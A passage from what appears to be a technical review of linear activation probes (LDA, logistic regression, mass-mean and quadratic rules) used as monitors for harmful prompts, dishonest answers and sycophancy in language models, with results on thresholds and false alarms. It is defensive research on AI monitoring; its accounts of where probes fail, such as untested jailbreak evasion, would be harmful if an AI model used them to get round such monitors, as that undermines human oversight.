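where yᵢ is +1 for positive texts and −1 for negative ones. As λ becomes very large, w approaches n₀n₁δ/(nλ), where n₀ and n₁ are the numbers of negative and positive texts. Its direction is then the estimated mean difference. Logistic regression therefore follows a path similar to that of shrinkage LDA and ends at the same difference-in-means probe. On separable data its other end is the widest-margin boundary, which depends only on the few training texts closest to it.

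The penalty's effect depends on the scale of the activations, so people who train probes often divide each coordinate by its standard deviation first. With a strong penalty, this scaling gives approximately the diagonal rule, so the result again depends on the choice of coordinates.

Shrinkage LDA and logistic regression perform similarly in practice. Mohammad and Bayazıt (2026), in *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics*, compared them on last-layer activations from four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, where the task was to detect harmful prompts. LDA with Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage was ahead by 0.2 to 1.9 points of F1, which combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of positives caught. (They average it over the harmful and benign classes and report it on a scale of 0 to 100.)

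### Mass-mean probes for truthfulness

Marks and Tegmark's mass-mean probe converts the difference-in-means score into a probability, s(δᵀx), where s(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Their covariance-corrected version is s(δᵀΣ⁻¹x), with Σ estimated after subtracting each class's mean from its examples. They intended the corrected version for texts from the same source as the training data, where the estimated covariance should still apply, and used the plain version on other datasets.

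"The Geometry of Truth" compared probes trained on simple true and false statements and found that plain mass-mean probes generalised to other datasets about as well as logistic regression. Changing activations along the mass-mean direction also had more effect than changing them along the logistic regression direction on whether the model treated a statement as true.

Later work supports the steering result but shows that the plain probe can be a poor detector. Sadeghi and Becker used true and false answers to questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions. They fitted the directions on 2,944 answers and tested them on 2,938 answers to other questions. Corrected directions reached an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.97 in all three models, well above that of the plain mean difference. But with λ = τ, close to the best setting for detection, the corrected direction changed the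 model's preference for true answers only 21% to 64% as much as δ did.

The training and test answers came from the same benchmark, which is the situation Marks and Tegmark recommended the correction for. The result therefore does not show whether the correction helps on a new kind of text, where the covariance may be different.

### Harmful prompts with and without shrinkage

Mohammad and Bayazıt found a much smaller gain from the covariance correction in their experiments on harmful prompts. They fit an LDA direction at every layer and score the last token's activation by its cosine similarity to that direction. A small neural network then classifies the prompt using seven features of the sequence of scores, such as the final score and the layer where the score first becomes high. The table gives the F1 of this whole system for different ways of choosing the directions. The last column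 is for Llama-3.1-8B with only 100 training samples.

| Direction at each layer | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | OLMo2-7B | 100 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 77.2 | 76.9 | 79.9 | – |
| LDA, no regularisation | 61.3 | 59.8 | 63.7 | 52.1 |
| LDA, diagonal covariance | 85.2 | 84.9 | 88.2 | 78.3 |
| Difference in means | 85.8 | 85.5 | 88.5 | – |
| LDA, fixed λ = 0.01 | 86.0 | 85.9 | 89.0 | 81.7 |
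| LDA, Ledoit–Wolf | 86.3 | 86.3 | 89.3 | 79.6 |

LDA with Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage scores 0.5 to 0.8 points higher than the difference in means. Even random directions score 77 to 80 because the network can compensate for a weak direction, so the comparison probably understates how much the directions differ as probes. The diagonal rule scores slightly lower than the difference in means, which ignores the covariance. This suggests that correcting the variances without the correlations did not help here.

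Leaving out regularisation lowers performance by 27.5 points with 100 samples, and the unregularised directions do worse than random ones. Mohammad and Bayazıt attribute this to having far fewer samples than dimensions. That explains the result for 100 samples, but the loss is still about 25 points with the full training set, which has more than 10,000 samples for 4,096 dimensions. With so many samples, estimation error alone should cause a much smaller loss. Numerical errors in inverting a nearly singular matrix are another possible cause.

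The paper recommends Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage especially for small samples, but the fixed λ scored 2.1 points higher with 100 examples. Ledoit–Wolf may have shrunk too little, as it tends to when a few directions dominate the variance. The fixed value of 0.01 also matches the average variance that Sadeghi and Becker measured in a middle layer of the same Llama model. If the variances were similar in this experiment, the fixed λ was close to Sadeghi and Becker's best setting.

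Mohammad and Bayazıt also report that directions fitted on different random splits had a cosine similarity above 0.97. Each split used 80% of the data for training, so any two training sets shared about 80% of their texts. The high similarity is therefore weaker evidence of reliability than it would be if the training sets didn't overlap.

### Signal in low-variance directions

A direction along which activations vary little can still carry information about a concept. Emneby and colleagues tested this in Llama-2-7B, by predicting people's birth years from the activations at their names, and in a small transformer trained on sequences from a known random process.

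The Llama-2-7B experiment used 8,000 prompts for 4,096 dimensions, so ordinary least squares had a unique solution. When this unpenalised probe was trained on 80% of the prompts, its mean squared error was 0.05 on those prompts and 0.38 on the rest. A ridge probe's error rose only from 0.27 to 0.28. The target's variance was 1, so the unpenalised probe was still useful on new prompts, though worse than the ridge probe. The covariance with birth year was within three standard errors of zero in 3,976 of the 4,096 principal directions, so most of the directions the unpenalised probe could use were indistinguishable from noise.

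Emneby and colleagues then checked whether the model used the probes' directions. They replaced the component of one person's activation along a probe's direction with the same component from a second person's activation, then measured how far the predicted decade of birth was from the second person's. The error was 13.7 with the unpenalised probe, the same as with no replacement, and 7.1 with the ridge probe. The ridge probe had an advantage because they had chosen its penalty to do well in this test, although they could only choose among directions fitted to predict birth year.

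In the small transformer, by contrast, the unpenalised probe's error on held-out sequences was less than a tenth of the ridge probe's. But changing activations along the unpenalised probe's directions had almost no effect on the output. The quiet directions contained reliable information that the network did not use. That is a serious problem for steering or for explaining how the network works, but not necessarily for detection. Someone who only needs a detector should choose λ by performance on held-out texts.

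The share of variance along an LDA direction can also differ greatly between models. Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, studied sycophancy in which a model gives in when a user insists on a claim or opinion. The LDA direction separating responses that gave in from those that held firm accounted for 0.1% of activation variance in Gemma-3-12B and 84.7% in Llama-3.1-8B. Separate logistic probes reached an AUROC above 0.9 in both models when trained and tested on the same kind of sycophancy, so good detection did not require a high-variance direction.

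When there are fewer examples than dimensions, LDA with little regularisation favours low-variance directions, wherever the signal is. Each dataset had 1,000 conversations, fewer than the number of dimensions, so the 0.1% does not show that the model stores sycophancy in a low-variance direction.

### When positive examples are rare

Monitoring data often contain thousands of harmless texts and only a few harmful ones. The usual pooled estimate weights the classes by sample count:

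S = ((n₀ − 1)S₀ + (n₁ − 1)S₁) / (n₀ + n₁ − 2),

where S₀ and S₁ are the estimated class covariances. With 1,750 negatives and 10 positives, the positive class gets a weight of 0.5%, so S is almost exactly the covariance of the negatives.

If the true class covariances are equal, this is a good use of the data, because the covariance can be estimated from the many negatives and the positives are needed only for their mean. If they are unequal, LDA corrects for the spread of the negatives and almost ignores the spread of the positives. Collecting more negatives makes the estimate more precise but does not correct this imbalance.

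Weighting the two class covariances equally does not solve the problem when there are only 10 positives, because their sample covariance S₁ measures variation in at most nine directions. If the true variance were 1 in every direction of a 4,096-dimensional space, S₁ would have a variance of about 455 in each of those nine directions and zero in the other 4,087. Averaging S₁ with S₀ makes LDA nearly ignore nine directions that depend on which positives were sampled, and leaves the relative weights of the other 4,087 unchanged. Equal weighting helps only when the builder has enough positives to estimate their spread, or another way to estimate it.

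The mean of the positives is also uncertain. In the same round cloud, the mean of 10 positives has an expected squared error of about 410, compared with 2.3 for the mean of 1,750 negatives. With only 10 texts in each class, both means would have an error of about 410, so the extra negatives roughly halve the total error in δ. Reducing it much further would take more positives.

In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025) tested whether extra negative examples help. They trained probes to detect spam emails with Gemma-2-9B and dishonest answers with Llama-3.3-70B, using either balanced training sets or all the available negatives (1,750 emails or 340 answers). The test sets were always balanced. The table shows the average gain from using all the negatives, for the five probes with the highest AUROC.

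| Task | Positives | Gain in AUROC | Gain in TPR at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam emails | 1–10 | 0.045 | 0.093 |
| Spam emails | 50–150 | 0.000 | 0.015 |
| Dishonest answers | 1–10 | 0.055 | 0.034 |
| Dishonest answers | 50–150 | 0.007 | 0.041 |

Extra negative examples raised AUROC mainly when positive examples were very scarce. These gains did not carry over reliably to another source. When the email probes classified text messages, using all the negatives lowered the true positive rate at a 1% false positive rate by 0.031 with 1 to 10 positives and by 0.059 with 50 to 150.

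These results do not settle how to pool the covariance, because Tyagi and Heimersheim did not test LDA or mass-mean probes. They tested logistic regression (with and without sparse features extracted from the activations), attention probes, and a comparison of each activation's cosine similarity to the two class means. Their logistic probes also gave the rare class extra weight in the loss, so the negatives could not dominate as they do in a sample-weighted covariance.

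They also used GPT-4o-mini to write additional spam emails based on 1 to 10 real ones. Doubling the number of positives this way raised AUROC by 0.026 on average, about as much as doubling the number of real examples. Expanding the set 10 or 20 times made the probes worse on average, and some generated emails were very similar to one another. Near-copies would be a particular problem for LDA with equally weighted classes, because they make the positive class look less spread out than it is.

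## What unequal covariance does to a linear probe

If the scores are Gaussian, the equally weighted LDA direction gives the highest AUROC of any linear score, even when the two classes have different covariances. The probe can still lose accuracy because the midpoint between the mean scores is usually the wrong threshold, another direction may work better at the threshold an operator needs, and a flat boundary cannot match the best curved one. To separate these losses from estimation error, we assume that the probe builder knows the means and covariances exactly.

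### The quadratic score

For Gaussian classes, the rule with the fewest errors still compares the log-likelihood ratio with log(π0/π1). Multiplying out the two densities gives the ratio as

q(x) = −½ xᵀ(Σ1⁻¹ − Σ0⁻¹)x + (Σ1⁻¹μ1 − Σ0⁻¹μ0)·x − ½ (μ1ᵀΣ1⁻¹μ1 − μ0ᵀΣ0⁻¹μ0) − ½ log(|Σ1| / |Σ0|).

This is the QDA score. Its first and last terms vanish when the covariances are equal. The last term corrects for volume. A widely spread class has a lower density near its own mean than a compact class because its probability covers a larger volume.

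Zhu and Khalili (2026), in *WAQS*, derive the same score for language-model activations and use its gradient to steer the model:

Σ1⁻¹(μ1 − x) − Σ0⁻¹(μ0 − x).

The gradient is the direction in which the evidence for the positive class grows fastest. When the covariances are equal, x cancels and the gradient is Σ⁻¹δ at every activation. When they are unequal, the gradient varies with the activation, so no single w matches its direction everywhere.

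If the positives are wider than the negatives in every direction, the boundary is an ellipsoid, and the rule flags everything outside it. If they are narrower in every direction, the boundary is again an ellipsoid, but the rule flags everything inside it. If they are wider in some directions and narrower in others, the boundary is usually a hyperboloid, which can have two separate sheets.

A mixed case has two coordinates and both class means at the origin. The negatives have variances 1 and 4, and the positives have variances 4 and 1. The determinants are equal, so q(x) reduces to ⅜(x₁² − x₂²), and with balanced classes the rule flags an activation when its first coordinate is larger in absolute value than its second. The boundary is a pair of crossed lines, and the error rate is 29.5%.

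### Two bell curves of different width

In one dimension the quadratic boundary becomes two cuts. In the example from the first section, benign scores have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and harmful scores have mean 2 and standard deviation 3. With the two classes equally common, the log-likelihood ratio is

q(x) = (8x² + 4x − 4)/18 − log 3,

which is zero at −1.99 and 1.49. It is lowest at −0.25, so below that point a lower score is stronger evidence of harm.

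Gyamfi, Brusey and colleagues (2017), in *Linear classifier design under heteroscedasticity in Linear Discriminant Analysis*, give the general formula for the cuts. For scores with means m0 and m1 and standard deviations σ0 and σ1, they are at

[m0σ1² − m1σ0² ± σ0σ1 √((m1 − m0)² + 2(σ1² − σ0²) log(π0σ1 / (π1σ0)))] / (σ1² − σ0²).

Gyamfi and colleagues also prove that the solution with the plus sign is the best single threshold for a probe that flags inputs with high scores. The table compares this threshold with the midpoint between the means, which LDA would use, and with the full quadratic rule.

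| Rule | Flags a score x when | False alarms | Missed positives | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Midpoint of the means | x > 1 | 15.9% | 36.9% | 26.4% |
| Best single cut | x > 1.49 | 6.8% | 43.3% | 25.0% |
| Quadratic rule | x < −1.99 or x > 1.49 | 9.1% | 34.1% | 21.6% |

Moving the threshold recovers 1.4 of the 4.8 points between the midpoint rule and the quadratic rule. The other 3.4 points require the second cut, which catches the 9% of harmful requests with scores below −1.99 but also flags another 2% of benign ones. q(x) also ranks requests better than x does, with an AUROC of 0.84 compared with 0.74.

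With unequal covariances, changing the priors can remove the cuts as well as move them. The log-likelihood ratio in this example never falls below −1.35, so if more than 79% of requests were harmful, the rule with the fewest errors would flag every request. The formula would then have a negative number under the square root and give no cuts.

### Equal means and a linear score that cannot rank

Suppose both classes have mean zero in 100 dimensions, with Σ0 = I and Σ1 = 4I. For any probe direction w, the scores of both classes are symmetric around zero, so a random positive outscores a random negative half the time, and every linear probe has an AUROC of 0.5.

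The length of x, however, separates the classes almost perfectly. Negatives have lengths close to 10 and positives have lengths close to 20. The quadratic rule flags activations longer than 13.6 as positive and makes fewer than one error in a million. Even if the positives' standard deviation were only 20% larger in each direction, the same kind of rule would still be useful, with an error rate of about 10%. This assumes 100 independent directions that all differ in the same way. The rule would have less evidence to combine if a few directions dominated the activations.

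A single threshold on a linear score also does slightly better than guessing, even though the AUROC is 0.5. Along any direction of length 1, a threshold of 1.36 flags 24.8% of positives and 8.7% of negatives, for a balanced accuracy (the average of the two classes' accuracies) of 58%. The wider class supplies most of the high scores, but it also supplies most of the very low ones, and the two effects cancel in the AUROC.

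### The best linear AUROC

The AUROC depends on the difference between the score of a random positive and the score of a random negative. If both classes have Gaussian scores, this difference is Gaussian too, with mean w·δ. Its variance is the sum of the two classes' variances, wᵀΣ0w + wᵀΣ1w. Therefore

AUROC(w) = Φ(w·δ / √(wᵀ(Σ0 + Σ1)w)),

which is Φ(SNR/√2), the same formula as for equal covariances. Since Φ always increases, the direction with the highest SNR also has the highest AUROC. By Fisher's argument, that direction is (Σ0 + Σ1)⁻¹δ, and the best linear AUROC is Φ(√(δᵀ(Σ0 + Σ1)⁻¹δ)).

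Su and Liu published this result in 1993 for medical tests that combine several biomarkers, such as the level of a protein in the blood. The formula weights the two covariances equally however rare the disease is, because every comparison in the AUROC is between one positive and one negative.

In the earlier example with δ = (2, 1), Σ0 = I and Σ1 = diag(4, 0.25), weighting the two covariances equally gives a direction with an AUROC of 0.897. If 90% of the training texts are negative, weighting the covariances by sample count lowers the AUROC to 0.873. The plain difference in means has an AUROC of 0.861.

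Only the sum of the two classes' covariances enters the formula, so differences between them can cancel. *Evaluating the role of correlation among markers in prediction models* (2026) shows how the best linear AUROC for two markers varies with their correlation in each class. Suppose both markers have variance 1 in each class and the class means differ by 1 on each marker. A correlation of 0.6 among positives and −0.6 among negatives then gives an AUROC of 0.84, the same as for two uncorrelated markers. A curved rule could use the opposite correlations to tell the classes apart.

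The formula holds if the scores are Gaussian, even if the activations are not. Ying and colleagues found that the scores within each class were largely normal in language models. They argue that this is plausible even for non-Gaussian activations, because a weighted sum of very many coordinates tends towards a normal distribution. Their measured AUROCs were also close to the curve Φ(SNR/√2), which they had not fitted to the data. However, AUROC is a weak test of normality because it depends mostly on the bulk of the scores, whereas performance at a strict threshold depends on the tail.

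### The best direction depends on which error matters

A single direction is best at every threshold when the classes have equal covariances, but generally not when the covariances differ. Anderson and Bahadur (1962), in *Classification into two Multivariate Normal Distributions with Different Covariance Matrices*, identified the admissible linear rules. A rule is admissible if no other linear rule can lower one of its two error rates without raising the other.

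The form of these rules follows from fixing one error rate and minimising the other. Let σ0 and σ1 be the standard deviations of w·x in the two classes. Suppose the threshold is z0 standard deviations above the negative mean score and z1 standard deviations below the positive one. The false positive rate is then Φ(−z0), the miss rate is Φ(−z1), and

z1 = (w·δ − z0σ0) / σ1.

For a fixed z0, the best w makes z1 as large as possible. Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives

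δ = (z0/σ0)Σ0w + (z1/σ1)Σ1w,

so that

w = (t0Σ0 + t1Σ1)⁻¹δ, with t0 = z0/σ0 and t1 = z1/σ1.

A stricter limit on false alarms raises t0 relative to t1. The probe then puts less weight on directions in which the negatives vary widely, even if the positives vary little there. If the limit is so strict that the probe misses more than half the positives, t1 becomes negative, because the positive mean is then below the threshold and a wider spread puts more positives above it.

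*Geometric interpretation of admissible linear decision boundaries for two multivariate normal distributions* (Bechtel, Gavin and Bachand, 1971) describes the same rules geometrically. When both error rates are below one half, you can find the boundary by growing an ellipsoid of equal density around each class mean until the two ellipsoids touch. The flat surface tangent to both at that point is an admissible boundary, and z0 and z1 are the sizes of the ellipsoids in standard deviations. Growing the ellipsoids at the same rate gives the two classes equal error rates, which minimizes the larger error rate. The boundary tilts if one ellipsoid grows faster than the other.

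The tilt can greatly change how many positives a probe catches at a given false positive rate. Suppose δ = (3, 3), the negatives have variances 1 and 9, and the positives have variances 9 and 1. The equally weighted LDA direction is (1, 1). With the threshold midway between the mean scores, both error rates are 17.1%, and every other linear rule has a higher error rate on at least one class. At a 10% false positive rate, the LDA direction catches 73% of positives, while the best direction for that rate, (1, 0.39), catches 77%. At 1%, the LDA direction catches 33% and the best direction catches 62%, because the best direction then puts almost all its weight on the coordinate where the negatives have variance 1.

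LDA's direction is always best at one operating point, where t0 = t1. The threshold there divides the gap between the mean scores in proportion to the two variances, with σ0² on the negative side and σ1² on the positive side. At other thresholds, some other direction does at least as well.

The exception is proportional covariances (Σ1 = cΣ0), where changing t0 and t1 only rescales the matrix, so every rule in the family has the same direction. Su and Liu showed that Fisher's direction then has the highest true positive rate of any linear rule at every false positive rate, as reported in *Combining Biomarkers by Maximizing the True Positive Rate* (Meisner, Carone and colleagues, 2019). The quadratic rule, whose score is not linear, still performs better.

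Minimising the total error also requires the two densities, weighted by the priors, to be equal at the threshold. This problem has no closed-form solution, since t0 and t1 depend on the same w that they determine. Earlier methods searched for the weights by trial and error, or wrote them as s and 1 − s and tried values of s between 0 and 1. Gyamfi and colleagues show that this range can be too narrow, particularly when one class is much more common than the other. Their algorithm starts from Fisher's direction, finds the best threshold, updates t0, t1 and w, and repeats. On one dataset, it was more than 60 times faster than the searches, but it may not find the best solution because the error rate can have several local minima.

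### What logistic regression converges to

Unequal Gaussian covariances violate logistic regression's assumption that the log-odds are linear. With unlimited data, it still converges to the w and b that minimise the expected log loss (−log of the probability that the probe assigns to the correct label). These weights give the best linear approximation to the true log-odds as measured by log loss, but they are not guaranteed to minimise errors or maximise AUROC.

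For Gaussian classes, the limiting direction has a simple form. At the minimum, the average predicted probability must equal the share of positives, and the predictions must also reproduce the average of x over the positive texts. Combining the two conditions with Stein's lemma, an identity for averages over a Gaussian, gives

w ∝ (π0k0Σ0 + π1k1Σ1)⁻¹δ,

where k0 and k1 are the average values of p(x)(1 − p(x)) in the negative and positive classes. This quantity is largest when p(x) is 0.5 and close to zero when the prediction is confident. The covariance of a class therefore counts for more if the class is common or if the probe is often unsure about its members.

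The limit is one of Anderson and Bahadur's directions, with weights set by log loss rather than by how the operator trades off the two types of error. If the classes are balanced and hard to separate, p(x) is near 0.5 for most texts, so k0 and k1 are nearly equal and the direction is close to that of equally weighted LDA. This may help explain why Ying and colleagues found the two methods so similar as reference probes. If the classes are unbalanced and hard to separate, the weights are close to the class shares, as in LDA pooled by sample count. The class shares in the training texts can therefore change a logistic probe's direction too, whereas with equal covariances they would change only its offset.

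Logistic regression's default threshold can also be poor. In the one-dimensional example with standard deviations 1 and 3, the fitted probability reaches 0.5 at a score of 0.88, where the error rate is 27.2%. The error rate at the midpoint is lower, at 26.4%, and the best single cut is above the midpoint, at 1.49. Harmful requests with very low scores cause the problem. Log loss penalises confident mistakes heavily, so fitting reduces the slope and lowers the cut to make these mistakes less confident, but the requests still score far below the cut and remain misclassified.

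Meisner and colleagues constructed an example with three biomarkers in which the direction fails badly. The biomarkers had skewed (lognormal) distributions, and one varied much more among healthy people than among patients. They fitted each method on 400 patients and 400 healthy people and tested it on 10,000 of each. At a 20% false positive rate, logistic regression caught 18% of patients, slightly worse than flagging people at random. Maximising the AUROC directly caught 24%, and maximising the true positive rate at that false positive rate caught 34%. They chose the example to illustrate this failure, so it shows how large the loss can be but not its usual size.

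### How large the loss is

Gilbert (1969) calculated error rates for classes with proportional covariances, and Musket (1971) later compared those rates with sampling experiments. The proportional case is a useful starting point because Fisher's direction is always the best linear one, so any avoidable loss comes from a poorly placed threshold or from using one threshold instead of two.

The table extends the earlier one-dimensional example to other spreads. The means are always 2 apart, the negatives have standard deviation 1, and the classes are balanced.

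| Standard deviation of positives | Error, midpoint cut | Error, best single cut | Error, quadratic rule | AUROC of x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.9% | 15.9% | 15.9% | 0.92 |
| 2 | 23.4% | 23.0% | 22.7% | 0.81 |
| 3 | 26.4% | 25.0% | 21.6% | 0.74 |
| 10 | 30.9% | 26.1% | 9.9% | 0.58 |

Doubling the positives' standard deviation raises the midpoint rule's error by 7.5 points, but the quadratic rule could avoid only 0.7 points of that increase. Most of the increase comes from greater overlap between the classes, which no rule can remove. When the positives' standard deviation is 10 times the negatives', the classes are easier to separate than when their spreads are equal, but only for a rule that can classify both tails as positive.

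The quadratic rule's advantage can be much larger in many dimensions, where small differences in spread add up. An artificial dataset that Gyamfi and colleagues used has two Gaussian classes in eight dimensions, with means 0.3 apart in each dimension. One class has variance 1 in every direction, and the other has variances between 0.12 and 12.06. LDA classified 76.0% of test examples correctly, and the algorithm for the best linear rule reached 78.7%. The Bhattacharyya bound, an upper limit on the optimal rule's error, implies that a quadratic rule with the true means and covariances would get at least 85%. Changing the direction and threshold therefore recovered less than a third of the gain available from a quadratic rule.

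The gains from a better linear rule were smaller on real data. Gyamfi and colleagues also tested their rule on ten public datasets, including handwritten digits, satellite images and spam. It was more accurate than LDA on eight of them, but by less than one percentage point on seven of those. It was four points less accurate on a dataset of liver disorders with 345 records. They attribute such losses to non-Gaussian classes, since a rule that minimises error for two Gaussians may not do so for other distributions.

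These calculations and bounds assume that the quadratic rule uses the correct covariances, but in practice the covariances have to be estimated. Marks and Dunn (1974) and Wahl and Kronmal (1977) used simulations to compare linear and quadratic rules when the covariances differ. The linear rule can be more accurate when the samples are small, even though its assumption of equal covariances is false. It estimates one covariance matrix from all the examples, whereas the quadratic rule estimates a separate matrix for each class. The extra estimation error can outweigh the benefit of a curved boundary.

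A later simulation, Connally's *Identifying Covariance Differences in Comparisons of Linear versus Quadratic Classification Rule* (2004), varied the covariance difference, the separation between groups, the number of predictors, the sample size, the priors and the number of groups. The quadratic rule had the lower internal error in every condition, where internal error is the error on the same examples that the rule was fitted to. A more flexible rule can fit chance patterns in its training sample more closely, so a lower internal error does not imply fewer mistakes on new examples.

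## Thresholds and false alarms when one class is more spread out

A monitor that checks every request to a language model needs a low false positive rate (FPR), because almost all requests are harmless. At 1% FPR, a million harmless requests a day produce 10,000 false alarms. AUROC is a poor measure of performance at such a low FPR, because the part of the ROC curve (TPR plotted against FPR) below 1% FPR can contribute at most 0.01 to the area. Two probes can therefore have the same AUROC while one catches far more positives at 1% FPR, which happens easily when the classes have unequal spreads.

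### The true positive rate at a fixed false positive rate

Suppose the scores are Gaussian, with standard deviation σ0 for benign requests and σ1 for harmful ones. With the threshold zσ0 above the benign mean, where z is 2.33 for 1% FPR and 3.09 for 0.1%,

TPR = Φ((w·δ − zσ0) / σ1).

The benign spread determines how far away the threshold is, and the harmful spread determines how many positives score above it. For a fixed gap between the mean scores, AUROC depends only on the sum σ0² + σ1², so swapping the two spreads leaves it unchanged. The table shows three probes with the same gap of 2 and the same AUROC of 0.74.

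| Benign SD | Harmful SD | TPR at 0.1% FPR | TPR at 1% FPR | TPR at 10% FPR | TPR at 50% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 36% | 46% | 59% | 75% |
| 2.24 | 2.24 | 1.4% | 7.6% | 35% | 81% |
| 3 | 1 | 0% | 0% | 3% | 98% |

In the last row, the threshold for 1% FPR is 7 above the benign mean, and only about three in ten million harmful requests score that high. That probe is the best of the three at 50% FPR, but an operator can't use a probe that flags half of all benign requests.

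The log-space AUROC that Cunningham and colleagues used for jailbreak detectors averages the TPR over FPRs from 0.1% to 10%. It does separate the three probes, with values of 0.46, 0.11 and 0.002. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) found that this measure closely tracked TPR at 1% FPR in experiments on harmful-intent probes.

A probe with a lower AUROC can catch more positives at a low FPR. In *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, Tong, Feng and Li (2016) simulated two features whose class means were 1 apart. All the variances were 1, except that the second feature had a variance of 6 among positives. By the formulas above, the first feature has an AUROC of 0.76 and the second 0.65, but at 1% FPR the first catches 9% of positives and the second 29%. From 1,000 simulated examples, they could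 conclude with confidence that the second feature was better at FPRs below 5%.

Greater spread in the harmful class raises the TPR only when the threshold is above the harmful mean, where the probe misses more than half the positives. If the means are 4 apart and the benign standard deviation is 1, the threshold for 1% FPR is below the harmful mean, so raising the harmful standard deviation from 1 to 3 lowers the TPR from 95% to 71%.

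### The best direction for a strict threshold

A strict threshold can also change which direction is best, as in the earlier example with δ = (3, 3), Σ0 = diag(1, 9) and Σ1 = diag(9, 1). The LDA direction is (1, 1), and scores along it have variance 10 in both classes.

The direction Σ0⁻¹δ = (3, 1/3) corrects for the benign covariance alone.

| Direction | AUROC | TPR at 0.1% FPR | TPR at 1% FPR | TPR at 10% FPR | TPR at 20% FPR |
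|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LDA, (1, 1) | 0.91 | 12% | 33% | 73% | 85% |
| Σ0⁻¹δ, (3, 1/3) | 0.85 | 51% | 62% | 75% | 79% |

LDA catches more positives than the other probe only at false positive rates (FPRs) above about 11%. Someone who chose between the two by AUROC would pick LDA, which catches about half as many harmful requests as the other probe at 1% FPR.

The direction Σ0⁻¹δ maximizes the gap between the class means, measured in benign standard deviations. It is one of Anderson and Bahadur's directions, and it is the best linear direction at the threshold where it catches half the positives. In this example, that threshold gives an FPR of 0.08%. At 1% FPR, its TPR is still within half a percentage point of the best possible.

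This direction uses the covariance of only the benign class, which usually has plenty of examples. When benign texts far outnumber harmful ones, LDA with a covariance pooled by sample count gives approximately the same direction. The imbalance that lowers this form of LDA's AUROC can therefore help a monitor with a strict limit on false alarms.

Another approach is to fit the direction for the required FPR directly. Meisner and colleagues search for a w of length 1 and a threshold t that maximise

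(1/n1) Σᵢ Φ((w·xᵢ − t)/h), summed over the positives,

while keeping the same average over the negatives at or below the permitted FPR. With a small h, each term is close to 1 for a flagged example and close to 0 otherwise, so the average approximates the TPR but changes smoothly with w. They prove that, as the sample grows, the FPR stays within the limit and the TPR approaches the best that any linear rule can achieve. The method makes no Gaussian assumption. However, its guarantee is for a fixed number of measurements and a growing sample, and a probe has thousands of coordinates. At 1% FPR, only a few benign examples near the threshold would constrain the fit, so overfitting is a serious risk.

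### Detecting harmful intent in 12 small models

Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, measured how far AUROC and TPR at 1% FPR can diverge in 12 language models from four families, with 0.5 to 1.3 billion parameters each. For each model, Llorente-Saguer fitted directions on 100 harmful instructions from AdvBench and 100 benign, everyday ones from Alpaca, and used another 50 prompts of each kind to choose the layer. The test set had 670 harmful prompts from three sources and 750 benign ones, including 250 from XSTest that look harmful but aren't.

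Every AdvBench prompt ended with a full stop and almost no Alpaca prompt did, so a classifier using only the final punctuation had an AUROC above 0.99. Llorente-Saguer therefore removed the final punctuation before extracting any activations.

The first direction is the mean difference, which the paper labels "LDA" even though it makes no covariance correction. The second starts from the mean difference and maximises a smooth approximation to the AUROC on the training prompts. The table gives averages over the 12 models. The last column is the TPR that each AUROC would imply if the scores were Gaussian with equal spreads.

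| Direction | AUROC | TPR at 1% FPR | TPR implied by equal spreads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 0.975 | 0.706 | 0.67 |
| Optimised for AUROC | 0.982 | 0.797 | 0.74 |

The two directions are only 9 degrees apart on average and their AUROCs differ by 0.007, but their TPRs differ by 0.091. Llorente-Saguer does not attribute the TPR gap to unequal covariance. When AUROC is close to 1, a small increase in it goes with a large increase in TPR even if the classes are equally spread out, which accounts for about 0.07 of the gap. Correcting for a covariance that both classes share could therefore produce most of the improvement. The 0.07 estimate is rough because it applies a nonlinear formula to averages over models.

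The figures for individual models are also uncertain, because only seven or eight of the 750 benign prompts lie above the threshold. In the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 model, optimising the direction raised the TPR from 0.654 to 0.834, but the 95% intervals (0.545 to 0.737 and 0.707 to 0.885) overlap slightly. In the instruction-tuned Llama-3.2 model, the TPR was 0.857 with both directions.

The choice of activations mattered about as much as the choice of direction. The main experiment took the maximum of each coordinate over the tokens of the raw prompt. In the four instruction-tuned models, Llorente-Saguer also used the last token of the prompt in the model's chat format, which raised the average TPR of the optimised direction from 0.813 to 0.908. None of the tests included jailbreaks designed to evade the probe, long conversations or languages other than English.

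### Why logistic probabilities are wrong when spreads differ

An operator might prefer to set the threshold on a probability, for example by flagging every request that is more than 90% likely to be harmful. Logistic regression gives a probability that always rises with the score. Gneiting and Vogel (2018), in *Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Curves*, prove that the true probability never falls as the score rises if and only if the ROC curve is concave, meaning that it never gets steeper from left to right. For Gaussian scores, the curve is concave only when the two standard deviations are equal. When they differ, any probability that always rises with the score, including the one from logistic regression, must be wrong at some scores.

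The fitted logistic probabilities can be far from the true ones. In the one-dimensional example with standard deviations of 1 and 3 and equally common classes, a request with a score of −3 is 88% likely to be harmful, but the fitted probability is about 15%. At the benign mean of 0, the true probability is 21% and the fitted one is about 40%.

Recalibration fixes only part of the problem. The pool-adjacent-violators algorithm, which Gneiting and Vogel recommend for non-concave curves, replaces the logistic curve with the best-fitting step function that never decreases. With enough data, it would assign a probability of 30% to every score below about 0.83 in this example. That probability is correct on average across those scores, but it hides the high risk at a score of −3. Recalibration also doesn't improve detection at 1% FPR, because it leaves the order of the high scores unchanged.

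A difference in class frequencies between training and use causes a separate error. If half the training texts are harmful but only one request in 1,000 is harmful in use, the operator has to subtract log 999, or 6.9, from the probe's log-odds.

### Setting the threshold from benign scores

The false positive rate depends only on benign requests, so the operator can set the threshold without any harmful examples. For instance, in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) set thresholds so that their classifiers refused 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chats with ChatGPT.

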